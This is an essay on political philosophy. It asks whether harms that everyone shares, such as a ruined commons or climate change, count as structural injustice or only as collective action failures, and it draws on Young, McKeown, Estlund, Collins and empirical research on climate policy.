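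Madison Powers and Ruth Faden take the opposite course in a 2019 book subtitled *Power, Advantage, and Human Rights*. Robert Guay explains in his review, *Structural Injustice*, that they begin with the core elements of well-being in a decent human life. Deprivation of these elements is unjust when it results from human rights violations or structural unfairness. They understand structural unfairness as some groups having unjustified control over others, which further disadvantages people who are already marginalized. A structure that treated everyone equally badly could not be unfair in this sense.

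It might still violate human rights. A government that denied every citizen a fair trial would violate the rights of each, without any need to compare them. Powers and Faden say that rights violations and structural unfairness are separable in principle but inseparable in ordinary conditions, and that one theory of structural injustice should cover both. So even a theory concerned with advantage leaves some room for an injustice that places nobody above anyone else. Guay objects that well-being plays a smaller role in the theory than Powers and Faden suggest, because a reader must already know what counts as unfair to apply it. Haslanger's definition faces much the same difficulty.

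### McKeown's three types

McKeown thinks that Young paid too little attention to power. She divides structural injustice into three types, according to what powerful agents know, want and are able to do:

| Type | Do powerful agents foresee or intend the injustice? | Could they remedy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | No, it is unintended and unforeseeable | No, only wholesale social change would |
| Avoidable | They can foresee it, but need not intend it | Yes, but they fail to |
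| Deliberate | They intend it, because they benefit from it | Yes, but they perpetuate it |

Young presents the housing shortage as what McKeown would call a pure case, but McKeown classes it as avoidable, relying on Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, about 90% of landlords have lawyers and about 90% of tenants do not. A legal aid programme for families in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. Governments could fund more such programmes, or give housing vouchers to all low-income families, but have mostly chosen not to. McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, because multinational clothing companies lobby and set industry standards in ways that keep labour cheap. She doubts whether any pure cases exist, though she calls climate change a contender.

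Only one of these types includes benefit in its definition. In the avoidable type, powerful agents are open to criticism because they could end the injustice and do not, whether or not they benefit from it. But the typology still involves unequal positions, since every type falls under McKeown's general definition, which says that structures are unjust when they result in "the oppression or domination of certain social groups". She also adopts the view that domination lasts because the dominant group keeps benefiting from it.

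Critics have asked whether McKeown's typology explains both what makes a harm structural and what makes it an injustice. Bulgan and Gentile (2024), in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*, report that Rossella De Bernardi questions whether an injustice is still structural if identifiable agents intentionally cause it or could change it. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown says a lot about structure but takes for granted what makes something an injustice. If Bufacchi is right, her typology helps us decide whom to blame for a structural injustice, but not whether a harm that everyone shares is one.

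Many unjust structures have beneficiaries, even if the definition of structural injustice does not require them. Wolff describes a kind of natural selection among social practices that may explain why. People with power are likely to change a practice whose side effects hurt them, but they may not even notice side effects that suit them and hurt others. Over time, the practices that survive tend to be those that reinforce privilege, although nobody planned this. On this account, we would expect any lasting structural harm to have beneficiaries, but collective action failures can be exceptions. In these cases, the powerful may suffer from a practice, know it and want it to end, and still be unable to stop it because none of them will act without the others.

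### Gaining and being better placed

Much of this disagreement comes from using "advantage" to mean two different things. A person gains if they end up better off than in the situation chosen as a baseline, such as one in which the harmful process never began. A person is better placed if they have more power, security or opportunity than other people in the same structure. Someone can have either kind of advantage without the other.

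In the clothing trade, as Young describes it, many people are better placed without doing especially well. Workers' wages often come to less than 6% of the retail price. The subcontractors who employ them are often close to insolvency, under pressure from exporters who are themselves under pressure from the big brands. A factory owner in this position may be poorer than he would be in a better-regulated industry, but he is still better placed than his workers because he can dismiss them for being ill and they have no comparable power over him.

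A person can also be better placed without using the position. Tamara Jugov, reviewing Browne and McKeown's collection, asks whether a sexist structure would still be unjust if individual men carefully avoided taking advantage of it, and perhaps even if nobody could detect any structural harm. If so, the relevant advantage is one of standing and power, and adding up what each person has gained would not measure it.

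The ten users of a shared resource make the difference exact. In the original example, using the resource brings the user 3 and costs all ten of them 1 each, so when everyone uses it, everyone ends at −7. Suppose now that one of them, the tenth user, gets more out of it than the others do, while the damage stays the same:

| Tenth user's private gain | Tenth user's result if all use it | Result for each of the other nine | Everyone's result if all stop |
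|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| 15 | +5 | −7 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | −7 | 0 |

With a private gain of 15, the tenth user suffers 10 of damage and still comes out 5 ahead, so he is a winner in the ordinary sense. An agreement that everyone should stop would leave him 5 worse off. Since not everyone loses, this is not a collective action failure for the whole group. All ten could still do better, for example if the nine paid him enough to stop, or if they stopped and let him carry on, which would leave him at +14 and each of them at −1. But in either case, the nine would get relief on terms that suit him.

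With a private gain of 8, he ends at −2, but would end at 0 if everyone stopped. He still has a reason to carry on, because his own use brings him 8 and harms him by only 1, whatever the others do. All the conditions for a collective action failure hold: each user does better by going ahead, everyone loses when all go ahead, and everyone would gain from an agreement to stop. Yet he is 5 better off than each of the others. The same is true, by different amounts, for any private gain between 3 and 10, because he still loses, but less than they do.

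A difference of 5 may be an injustice, depending on where it leaves people and what causes it. Suppose that each user starts with 10 and needs at least 5 to live decently. When everyone uses the resource and the tenth user gains 8, he is left with 8 and each of the other nine with 3. All ten are poorer, but only the nine have fallen below what they need to live decently. They may have little to complain about if he gets more because he rises earlier than they do, but they have a strong complaint if he gets more because the law allows only his family to own a boat, even though he too has lost 2.

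The process enables the tenth user, as Young's definition requires, if we compare his position with the others', since his brings him 5 more than any of them gets from theirs. It hardly enables him if the baseline is a world in which nobody uses the resource, because it takes him from 10 to 8. The comparison with the other users is closer to how Young writes, and it allows that people favoured by a structure can still bear some of its costs. Her 2003 lecture says that the owners of apartment complexes and the heads of zoning boards are also under structural constraints, though they are in more powerful positions than Sandy.

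The tenth user's position also affects what agreement the ten are likely to reach. If talks fail, he loses 2 and each of the others loses 7, so he is under less pressure to agree. He might accept a deal only if the nine stop and he carries on. He would then end at +7 and each of the others at −1, which is better for everyone than no deal. An observer who saw only a collective action failure could call this a success, since all ten have gained by cooperating. The nine could reply that he has used his lighter losses to gain a privilege.

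A harm can leave everyone worse off and still place some people above others, so it can be both an injustice and a collective action failure. This breaks the link between premises 1 and 2 of the no-advantage argument, because "advantage" can mean either a gain over the baseline or a better position than others. The tenth user, with 8, has only the second kind, which is the kind Young's definition requires. Even the strictest reading of her sentence therefore cannot exclude structural injustice merely because everyone has lost. The choice between the strict and loose readings matters only when people are equally badly placed, as they are when all ten end at −7.

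## Whether everyone can be wronged when no one gains and no one is to blame

On the strict reading of Young's definition, ten identical users who ruin a shared resource cannot suffer structural injustice. They might still suffer another kind of injustice, if injustice does not always depend on comparing people.

### A law that imprisons everyone

In a 1974 article, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from noncomparative justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* explains the difference with a pie. How large a slice John should get is a matter of comparative justice, because it depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie and what principle governs the sharing. But if somebody has already promised John the whole pie, the promise alone settles what he can claim. A noncomparative injustice is treatment that wrongs a person whatever happens to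 anyone else.

The two kinds of justice can conflict. Suppose several candidates equally deserve an academic honour, but the university is not allowed to award enough honours for all of them. Honouring only some is unfair to the rest, while honouring nobody treats them all alike but gives every candidate less than they deserve.

A harsher example is a law that sends every adult, each in turn, to prison for a year without charge or trial. The members of parliament who passed it serve their year like everyone else, and so do the guards. Nobody profits, and over a lifetime nobody does better than anyone else. Yet each prisoner can complain that they did nothing to deserve prison and had no chance to say so. Telling them that their neighbours will be imprisoned too would not answer that complaint.

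Members who voted for the law have a weaker complaint, because they chose it. Arguably they have waived their complaint, although voting for a bad law does not deserve a year in prison. If every adult had voted for the law and still supported it, it would look more like a strange communal discipline than an injustice. So a person can still complain when everyone else suffers the same treatment, but perhaps not if they consented to it. People who overuse a pasture have contributed to its ruin, but they usually have not consented to it.

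A ruined commons can also deprive people of something they can claim regardless of what others have. Some philosophers hold that justice requires everyone to have enough. If all ten users overuse the commons, each is left with 3, less than the 5 they need to live decently. Such a principle must be combined with others when there is too little for everyone, but here there was enough until the users overused the commons.

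However, a claim of justice is normally a claim against someone. People wrote the prison law, but nobody decided that the resource should be ruined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can call an outcome unjust only metaphorically if no agent contributed to it, as when cancer kills a talented person young. The encyclopedia adds that the agents can be all the people who could have prevented a bad outcome by acting together but have so far failed to. On that view, the ten users are both agents and victims. But if no single user has done anything wrong, it is much less clear that their failure wrongs anyone.

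### Estlund's hurricane

Estlund (2020), in *What’s Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, starts from what people mean when they call their situation an injustice. They think that it merits grievance attitudes, such as resentment and indignation, which fit a wrong and do not fit mere bad luck. A man who stubs his toe on a stone may get angry with it, but his anger is a mistake. Estlund asks whether grievance attitudes could be fitting because of a social structure alone, whatever anyone had or had not done. His argument that they could not has five steps:

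1. Structural injustice wrongs people, so it makes grievance attitudes fitting, at least where nobody has a good excuse.
2. A social pattern, such as poverty in one group and wealth in another, is the same pattern whatever brought it about.
3. A natural event such as a hurricane could therefore bring about any such pattern.
4. Grievance attitudes do not fit the effects of a purely natural event.
5. So the pattern alone cannot make grievance attitudes fitting, and no injustice consists in the pattern alone.

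Young seems to accept step 4, because she says that Sandy's situation is not like having a hurricane blow her house away. The argument does not assume that every wrong needs a wrongdoer, an assumption Young would reject. It allows that a social cause might add something a hurricane lacks, but someone would have to explain what.

Step 3 may seem surprising, since people usually think society produces social patterns. Estlund supports it with examples. Hurricanes could ruin people in one region year after year and spare those in another, leaving some people deprived and giving others opportunity, as Young's definition requires. In the imaginary town of Plainville, the police deter strong citizens from mugging weak ones until a hurricane puts the force out of action for several years. The strong then dominate the weak, even if they never mug anyone, because they could mug them without fear of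 punishment.

Even a pattern in how people act could have a natural cause. Suppose that some employers tend to hire men, an equal number tend to hire women, and others show no preference, and that none of them is at fault. If a pandemic then kills mainly employers in the last two groups, the survivors will favour men overall, although none of them has changed how they hire.

Estlund's argument applies to harms that fall on everyone equally. A drought could leave each of the ten users with 3, just as overuse does, and they would have nobody to resent. The argument also applies to harms that leave some people better off than others, as the regional hurricanes show. If one user came through the drought with 8 because his land had a deeper well, the others might ask him to share, but they would not have been wronged. The argument therefore does not support the advantage condition, since it implies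 that a pattern of losses is not enough to wrong anyone, whether the losses are equal or unequal.

In the talk *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, Estlund (2025) suggests why it still seems to matter whether anyone gains. Structures that strike people as unjust usually resemble the results of someone's wrongful favouritism, so people ask who benefits, as if they were looking for a culprit. The impression of a wrong may persist even when there is no culprit, much as someone can feel in danger on a ledge they know is safe.

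This would help to explain why people call a housing shortage unjust more readily than a traffic jam. It would also make both reactions poor evidence of whether anyone has been wronged. If people imagine wrongdoing because someone gains, they may also overlook a real wrong when no one does. Explaining why people have an impression does not prove it false, though, and Estlund's 2020 draft presents the hurricane argument as a serious challenge to the idea of structural injustice, not a refutation.

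### Looking for more culprits

Estlund published a later version of the paper in *Ethics* in 2024. According to Collins, it presents the problem as a dilemma. If injustice always requires culprits, the concept excludes many cases that people want it to cover, such as large racial disparities for which nobody is clearly at fault. If it does not require culprits, it can cover those cases, but then it is hard to say what the victims may resent. Young and Haslanger want the concept to cover such cases and also to give the victims a grievance.

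Philosophers already disagreed about this. Estlund quotes Elizabeth Anderson's view that the world is just once everyone has done everything that justice requires of them. On that view, a commons failure among people who have all done their duty cannot be an injustice, however bad it is. John Rawls, by contrast, thought that many separate transactions, each fair, could gradually undermine the background conditions that justice requires.

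One way to ease the dilemma is to look harder for culprits. Young examines several of the people Sandy deals with and finds none of them at fault, but Estlund thinks she stops too soon, because she does not look closely at lawmakers, lobbyists and voters. People can do wrong by omission, as when a driver fails to brake, or through negligence, as when a driver speeds past a school and hits a child. A builder who uses materials that the building code forbids wrongs the people killed when the building collapses many years later, even if he died long before. Estlund also counts wrongs for which someone has a good excuse, such as stealing to avoid eviction. With all of these included, he thinks it is unclear whether any convincing case of structural injustice is free of individual wrongdoing.

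In a commons, the most obvious people to blame are the users themselves. In the ten-user example, anyone who holds back gives up 2 and spares the other nine a total of 9, whatever the others do. If the users know this and could stop without serious hardship, it is hard to see why they would be innocent merely because everyone else is doing the same. Ten neighbours who throw rubbish into one another's gardens all do wrong, even if every garden gets the same amount. On this view, overuse is ordinary wrongdoing by ten people, and explaining it requires no special theory of structures. But users who need the resource to feed their children may have an excuse or even a justification.

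Suppose that at first none of the users could have known that they were harming the resource. Once they find out, they may all have a duty to help restore it, and anyone who refuses is at fault. But this fault comes too late to explain why the damage was already an injustice when they discovered it. Estlund calls this the "unjust already" problem. The problem is less serious when a harm builds up over decades, because people who learn about it early and carry on are at fault for the later damage, which may eventually make up most of the total.

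### Slice and Patch

It is harder to find a culprit when each person's duty depends on what someone else will do. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) describes a patient who will die unless one doctor, Slice, cuts him open and another, Patch, stitches him up. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony instead of painlessly. Each doctor is going to play golf whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because nobody will stitch the wound, and Patch cannot help, because there will be no wound to stitch. The patient dies, but each doctor's unwillingness excuses the other.

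Many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. But three plausible claims now conflict:

- It is wrong to leave the patient to die.
- Nothing is wrong unless some agent had an obligation to act differently.
- Neither doctor had an obligation to act differently.

Estlund rejects the second claim. He proposes that there can be a "plural requirement", a moral requirement that covers what several people do but does not bind any one of them. It has three parts. If Slice cuts, Patch is obliged to stitch. If Patch stitches, Slice is obliged to cut. And it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches. The third part is necessary because neither doctor is obliged to do anything under the first two while both are on the golf course. Estlund does not define the "ought" in the third part, so his proposal describes the puzzle precisely without fully solving it.

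The doctors are not blameless, since both would let the patient die so they could play golf. Estlund's draft on structural injustice counts objectionable attitudes as a kind of culpability, which would give the patient something to resent even if neither doctor acted wrongly.

A harm that everyone shares can occur without even this kind of fault. Suppose ten households live behind a sea wall that will hold only if each keeps its own stretch sound. Every household would gladly spend a month on repairs if it were sure the others would too, but none trusts the others, so nobody starts, and the sea floods all ten homes. This is an assurance problem. The households are in the position of both the doctors and the patient, except that they were willing to help. Perhaps one of them should have called a meeting, which is a reasonable criticism of ten neighbours but not of ten million strangers who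 cannot reach one another.

Estlund's plural requirement allows us to say that the wall ought to have been repaired, but it does not follow that the households can resent anyone for the flood. The only answer to who wronged a household is a combination of people that includes the household's own members.

In the ten-user example, a user who holds back does some good even if nobody else holds back, whereas a household that repairs only its own stretch of wall does none. How easily the parties to a commons failure can excuse themselves therefore depends on how much good one party's restraint does when the others carry on.

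### Collins's reply

Collins argues that Estlund misunderstands what a social structure is. Estlund treats it as a state of affairs that we can consider apart from its causes, so he thinks a hurricane could produce the same one. For Collins, a structure is an object that lasts over time and consists of people in roles with certain relations between them. A rental market, for example, stays in place as individual landlords and tenants come and go. On this view, people make up the structure, as clay makes up a statue, rather than merely causing it. If this is right, step 2 of the hurricane argument fails, because taking away the people would also take away the structure.

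Resenting an object that has no mind may still seem odd, but Collins defends it by asking what blame is for. Philosophers have suggested that its point is to bring people's moral understanding closer together, to protest, or to show commitment to a rule that someone has broken. Anger at a structure can do these things if its audience is different from its target. A tenant may be angry at the housing system, for example, while the audience for that anger is the landlords, planners and voters who keep the system going. The tenant need not think any of them is to blame, because they can do very little differently without withdrawing from society. But unlike a hurricane, they can listen and gradually change what they do.

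Some philosophers think that resentment demands a response from its target, such as an apology or a promise to reform. Collins replies that people can respond on a structure's behalf, as a country's leader may apologise for something the state did centuries earlier. She adds that if resentment still seems out of place, contempt or disapproval may fit. These attitudes respond more to a bad character than to a lack of regard for others, and a structure's culture and habits are something like a character.

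On this account, Slice and Patch may not be a case of structural injustice. In the later version of the story, the doctors refuse because they are racist and the patient is Black. Collins thinks even this would be structural injustice only if the doctors' roles and relations steered them towards refusing, in a way that made them less to blame. Otherwise, a theory of resentment towards structures does not have to account for the case. The same would be true of the households behind the sea wall, unless some feature of their society explained why they did not trust one another.

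Collins does more to show that people can rightly resent a structure than to show which structures deserve it. City traffic also depends on people in lasting roles, including commuters, planners and employers who set office hours. Anger about traffic could be a useful protest and might persuade employers to stagger those hours. Collins suggests that a grievance attitude can be warranted if it serves one of the purposes of blame, and she assumes that a warranted grievance is enough to show that there has been a wrong. Together, these claims risk making every regular traffic jam a wrong. Adding a standard for what people are due, such as having enough to live decently, could avoid this. The theory would then explain how people could resent a structure for leaving them below that standard when no individual was to blame.

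One could instead answer Estlund by keeping the word "injustice" and giving up the resentment. Estlund thinks this would greatly change what people usually mean by structural injustice. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, doubts people could do it in practice. Young wants people to take responsibility for changing unjust structures without blame or guilt. Smyth imagines telling well-meaning homeowners in Sandy's city how they contribute to problems like hers, while assuring them that nobody blames them. They would probably feel ashamed or guilty anyway. Smyth's evidence is that people often defend themselves by saying they had no choice or the problem is someone else's job, which they would not need to do if they had no bad feelings to suppress. Even if Smyth is right, guilt can be hard to avoid and still be unjustified, as it is for many people who survive accidents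 that kill others.

### A grievance that equals could share

Estlund and Collins disagree most clearly about commons failures caused by lasting arrangements. Suppose that under an old village rule, any family that leaves part of its grazing right unused for a year loses that part for good. Every family keeps as many cattle as its right allows, so the pasture is slowly dying. The families are equally rich and powerful, and none of them chose the rule.

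On Collins's account, each family could resent this arrangement without resenting its neighbours. The rule and its roles have outlasted many generations of herdsmen, and they push each family towards overgrazing. A family would address its anger to all the families in the village, itself included. Ten strangers who empty a lake of fish in a single summer would probably have no such grievance, because no lasting roles led them to do it.

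On Estlund's more demanding view, the families could call the loss of the pasture a wrong only if they found someone who had failed in a duty. Their ancestors may have been careless when they made the rule, or the village council may have neglected to review it. If the families searched honestly and found no one, they could call the loss terrible and try to stop it, but they could not call it a wrong, except perhaps in the sense of a plural requirement that binds none of them.

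Either way, the families should want to change the rule. If Collins is right, they can demand the change as victims of an injustice, but because they are equals, they still have nobody to claim compensation from.

### Domination without a dominator

Young names domination alongside deprivation. Some readers of Karl Marx think a whole society can live under domination, including those at the top, although the word usually suggests that one person has power over another. In *Dismantling Domination*, Polychroniou interviews one such reader, the political theorist William Clare Roberts, who argues that Marx was mainly concerned with domination, not economic inequality in itself. In one example of domination, a worker usually obeys an employer who can fire him at will, even if the employer never threatens him.

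According to Roberts, Marx's innovation was to see that capitalists also depend on a power they do not control. A mill owner who shortens the working day may lose business to rivals who do not, and if he persists, one of them will replace him. Everyone's livelihood depends on many other people's decisions, which nobody can predict or control. Roberts calls this "all-round social domination". The historian Moishe Postone defended a similar reading in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), arguing that capitalism subjects people to impersonal pressures that their own labour creates, and that class rule does not fully explain these pressures.

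If Roberts and Postone are right, everyone could suffer an injustice even if nobody was better placed than anyone else. People could also have a complaint about losing control over their lives even while growing richer, because the complaint would not be about money.

Many theories of domination exclude this possibility because they require someone who dominates. The philosopher Philip Pettit says that one person is dominated by "another agent or agency" with a power of interference that the person does not control. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), likewise requires a social relationship in which some other person or group holds arbitrary power. Suppose a baker goes out of business because thousands of customers switch to a supermarket. No single customer had the power to ruin her, and the customers never decided anything as a group. On these theories,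 she has suffered a hardship but not domination. She might count as dominated if the power belonged to something that could be an agent, as an AI system perhaps could.

In Pettit's and Lovett's theories, people can dominate one another. If ten armed neighbours could each shoot any of the others without being punished, each would live at the mercy of the other nine. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny is concerned instead with inferiority to other people. None of these neighbours would be inferior to the others, since they all have the same power. Nor can anyone be inferior to a market in this sense, because a market is not a person.

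This is partly a disagreement about how to use the word "domination", but it also matters whether market pressure is more like a natural force or more like one person's power over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the market is just a neutral arena for trade, justice concerns only how each trader behaves. If it is a system of rules that people could change together, for instance by law, we also have to ask whether its results are just. This distinction helps Roberts, because competition clearly depends on rules people have made. It may also raise Estlund's question again about who, if anyone, is at fault for not changing them.

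Capitalism is not a clear example of domination among equals. Burgis, in *Marx's Inferno*, an essay on Roberts's book of the same name, argues that market forces alone do not produce capitalism as Marx understood it, which also requires workers who own no property and are willing to sell their labour to capitalists. A mill owner may be at the mercy of the market, but he can still dismiss his workers, who have no such power over him. Roberts can accept this, since he says that market domination affects the other kinds of domination people experience, not that it replaces them.

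A cleaner example would be a town of weavers who all own their looms and employ nobody. Each works a little longer every year to keep up with the others, until they are all exhausted and no richer. On Pettit's and Lovett's theories, this is a collective action failure without domination, and the weavers could end it with an enforceable agreement to work shorter hours. On Roberts's reading, they need the same agreement, but they have lost more than free time, because no weaver can now decide when to stop work without risking his living.

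## Climate change read as a collective action failure

A country that closes a coal-fired power station bears the whole cost of replacing it but shares the benefit of a slightly cooler planet with every other country. If it keeps the station open, it gets all the electricity and shares the damage with the rest of the world. Each government therefore does best if the others cut their emissions and it does not. On this reading, warming can continue even though hardly any government wants it.

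The Ink's *The case for climate unilateralism* gives figures for the United States, based on older estimates of climate damage. The Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, would cost Americans roughly $80 for each ton of carbon emissions avoided. Each of those tons would save the world $200, but Americans would get only about $40 of that. Suppose that the world consisted of five blocs like the United States, and that each had to decide whether to cut one ton:

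| How many of the other four cut | A bloc's result if it does not cut | Its result if it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$40 |
| Two | +$80 | +$40 |
| All four | +$160 | +$120 |

In this five-player prisoner's dilemma, each bloc is $40 better off if it does not cut emissions, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, each ends up with $0 instead of the $120 it could have had.

Real states differ far more than these blocs do, but that does not refute the reading. A commenter on Joseph Heath's blog post *Hobbes’s difficult idea* illustrated this with made-up figures. Cutting emissions costs the United States 1,000, Canada 500 and Senegal 100, while unchecked warming would cost them 1,500, 700 and 5,000. If joint cuts prevented all of the damage, all three would gain, by 500, 200 and 4,900 respectively, though Senegal has by far the most at stake. Another commenter compared a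 rich American oil shareholder with a Senegalese farmer, and supposed that the shareholder would do better over ten years if nobody cut emissions. The case for a collective action failure is therefore stronger when the parties are states than when they are individuals.

### A bargain that every state would accept

In *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy* (2021, paperback 2025), Heath argues that climate change is fundamentally a collective action problem and not an issue of distributive justice, which concerns who should have how much. One of his reasons is that if economies keep growing, people in 2100 will on the whole be richer than people today, even after paying for climate damage. Having no climate policy at all would then satisfy a theory that requires each generation to leave the next one no worse off, so such a theory cannot explain what is wrong with present emissions.

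This argument assumes that wealth can make up for what warming destroys. A richer society can rebuild a flooded road, but it is much less plausible that wealth could compensate islanders for losing their homeland and way of life. The argument is also about generations as a whole, and a richer generation can still include people ruined by warming.

Heath asks instead what rules present and future people would accept if they could all bargain for their own advantage. He thinks they would forbid free riding and want policies that make some people better off and nobody worse off, so the winners must actually compensate any losers.

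The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach apply a similar test to treaties in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). No world government can force a state to sign a climate treaty, so they require that every state consider itself better off under the treaty. They call this condition International Paretianism, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. They agree that rich countries should do more for poor ones, but doubt that a climate treaty is a good way to do it. They also think too few states would sign a treaty designed to punish past emissions.

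Posner and Weisbach's condition is realistic, but it favours states that have little to fear from warming. Suppose unchecked warming in the invented example costs Canada only 400 instead of 700. Since cutting emissions costs it 500, Canada would lose 100 by joining the treaty, and the others would have to pay it at least that much for Canada to join. Senegal gains the most from a treaty, so it might pay Canada to stop harming it. The condition would allow this because its baseline is a world without a treaty, in which every state emits as much as it likes. A state can then ask for payment to give up emissions it may never have had a right to.

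### Free riding as unfairness

Heath says that it would clearly be unjust to let warming reach dangerous levels, and that the difficulty is to explain why. He calls today's largely unrestricted emissions "simple unfairness", because people are taking more out of a system of cooperation than they put in. He includes future generations in this system. People who save for old age pay for investments that younger workers will use, and those workers later produce what the savers consume in retirement. Someone who emits without paying for the damage benefits from this system and leaves the damage to others, many of whom are not yet born.

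Heath can call emissions unfair and still deny that climate change is an issue of distributive justice. His complaint is like the one against a passenger who travels without a ticket. That passenger treats the paying passengers unfairly whether he is richer or poorer than they are, and one can object to what he did without having a view on how wealth should be shared.

Vanderheiden (2016), in *Climate Change and Free Riding*, makes a similar charge against individuals who enjoy a stable climate but refuse to do their share to keep it stable. The charge rests on a principle of fairness from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that when people restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise, those who have benefited owe them the same restraint in return. Vanderheiden thinks the principle needs some modification to fit climate change. One difficulty is that nobody can decline the benefits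 of a stable climate, so receiving them doesn't amount to agreeing to contribute.

Vanderheiden also argues that collective action analysis better explains the duty to act than principles about harm do. A principle about harm has to connect what one person does with a bad result, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular driver's exhaust. But a driver who benefits from other people's restraint without doing a fair share is free riding, whether or not anyone can trace the harm.

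Similar reasoning applies to states. A country that preserves its rainforest gives up farmland and timber, while everyone benefits from the carbon stored in the trees. In *Fairness, Free-Riding and Rainforest Protection*, Armstrong uses the principle of fairness to argue that outsiders should help pay for this. On this argument, the payment is a duty rather than charity, and it does not depend on the forest country's bargaining power.

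Free riding requires somebody else's restraint. If all ten users of a shared resource carry on, none of them is exploiting anyone's sacrifice. If four hold back, the other six are each 4 units better off because of restraint they do not share, and the four can resent them for it. Climate politics is more like the second case, since some governments, firms and households have already paid to reduce their emissions.

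According to premise 4 of the no-advantage argument, harms of this kind are a collective action failure "and nothing more". If Heath and Vanderheiden are right, "nothing more" is false of climate change, because the failure contains an injustice. A defender of the premise might answer that this injustice concerns only who pays to address the warming, and that the warming itself wrongs nobody. That reply may work against the four users' complaint, but not against Heath, who objects to the emissions themselves. His objection still does not make climate change a structural injustice, because people in any social position can free-ride, just as any passenger can travel without a ticket.

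### Whether states behave like free riders

The theory may describe the incentives correctly and still be a poor account of what governments do. In a 2020 review, Aklin and Mildenberger drew on quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials and other insiders, and found the evidence for the theory weak.

One of the cases Aklin and Mildenberger use to test the collective action reading is the American decision in 2001 to abandon the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries. The United States was then the world's largest emitter. If other governments had been willing to act only if the United States did too, many should have dropped their plans. Aklin and Mildenberger find that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, and whether or not a treaty against free riding was in force. The European Union, for example, opened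 its market in emission permits in 2005 without the Americans.

They also point to survey research in which many people support climate policy at home even if other countries do nothing. This is weaker evidence, because people give up nothing by telling a survey that they support a policy. Governments may also care less about what most voters tell pollsters than about opposition from a few well-organised industries.

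Aklin and Mildenberger instead explain climate policy by conflict within countries, between those who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. They argue that their theory and the collective action theory often predict the same thing. Both can explain why a country with a large coal industry refuses to sign a treaty, either because the coal industry got its way or because cutting emissions would cost the country too much. A change of policy after an election may be more informative. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on leaving the Paris Agreement, and Joe Biden campaigned in 2020 on bringing the United States back into climate diplomacy. The country's exposure to warming had hardly changed in four years, but a different coalition had won.

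Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, object that the review tests predictions that the theory does not make. Standard models of collective action do not imply that governments will match one another's policies, or that they will do nothing without a treaty. Suppose, for example, that each ton of emissions does $200 of damage, shared equally among ten countries. Each country saves itself $20 for every ton it cuts, so it will make all the cuts that cost less than $20 a ton, with or without a treaty. If one country stops cutting, the other nine still save $20 a ton and have no reason to stop. The collective action failure is that no country makes the cuts that cost between $20 and $200 a ton, although every country would gain if all of them did.

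This is a good objection. The European Union's persistence after 2001 refutes the idea that governments act only if others do, but governments may still do much less than they would under an enforceable agreement. Domestic conflict is also compatible with free riding between countries, because domestic politics can determine how burdensome a government finds a policy, and the government may still prefer that other countries take on the burden.

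Aklin and Mildenberger replied the same year in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection does not supply evidence of free-riding. If the theory is consistent with governments carrying on as before when another country leaves a treaty, then their doing so is evidence neither for nor against it.

A later study, *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025), tests a version of the theory that does predict how governments respond to one another. If each further cut does less good than the one before, a country has less reason to act when others have already done a lot, so national efforts should move in opposite directions. The study found that they move together, based on records of climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. When the number of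 laws passed elsewhere doubled, a country's chance of passing one the next year was about 19 percentage points higher, after allowing for the country's own trend. The average chance was about one in three. Two indices of climate policy strictness showed the same pattern for smaller groups of countries.

Melnick also looked at what other countries did after the two American elections. Free riders should have done more after Trump's victory in 2016, to make up for lost American effort, and less after Biden's in 2020. Countries passed climate laws slightly less often after the 2016 election, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. After the 2020 election, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. Governments had other reasons to pass laws during the pandemic, though the result held when Melnick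 allowed for trends and differences between months.

Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. A country that adopts an ambitious policy shows that it expects to benefit from clean energy, and others become more confident that they will benefit too. In Melnick's model, governments are still tempted to free ride, but learning can outweigh that temptation. Melnick stresses that these results are correlations. Something that affects all countries at once could explain part of them. The results also concern the direction in which countries move, and countries can follow one another towards more ambitious policies while all still doing too little.

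### Whether cutting emissions alone pays

A more direct test is to measure the payoffs. Climate change is a collective action failure only if a country loses by cutting emissions alone, at least when the cuts are deep. Bilal and Känzig (2025) conclude in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* that large economies would gain from cutting most of their emissions whatever other countries do.

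The domestic cost of carbon is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does inside the country that emits it. The marginal abatement cost is the cost of avoiding one more ton, and it rises as a country uses up the cheap options. A country that cares only about itself should keep cutting emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals its domestic cost of carbon. A planner for the whole world would compare the abatement cost with the damage in all countries together, and so would always cut more.

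Bilal and Känzig estimate the damage using the average temperature of the whole planet, whereas most earlier studies compared a country's output with its own temperature. Global temperature varies naturally with El Niño and the solar cycle. For each year from 1960 to 2019, they predict it from the two years before and treat the difference between the actual and predicted values as a shock. They then follow output per person for the next ten years, allowing for oil prices, interest rates, recessions and world growth. Scaled to 1°C, a shock reduces output per person by more than 10% at its worst, in both the United States and the European Union. The same method applied to local temperature finds much smaller effects, which are not statistically significant. They attribute this difference to heatwaves, droughts and storms, which are much more closely linked to global temperature than to the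 temperature of a single country.

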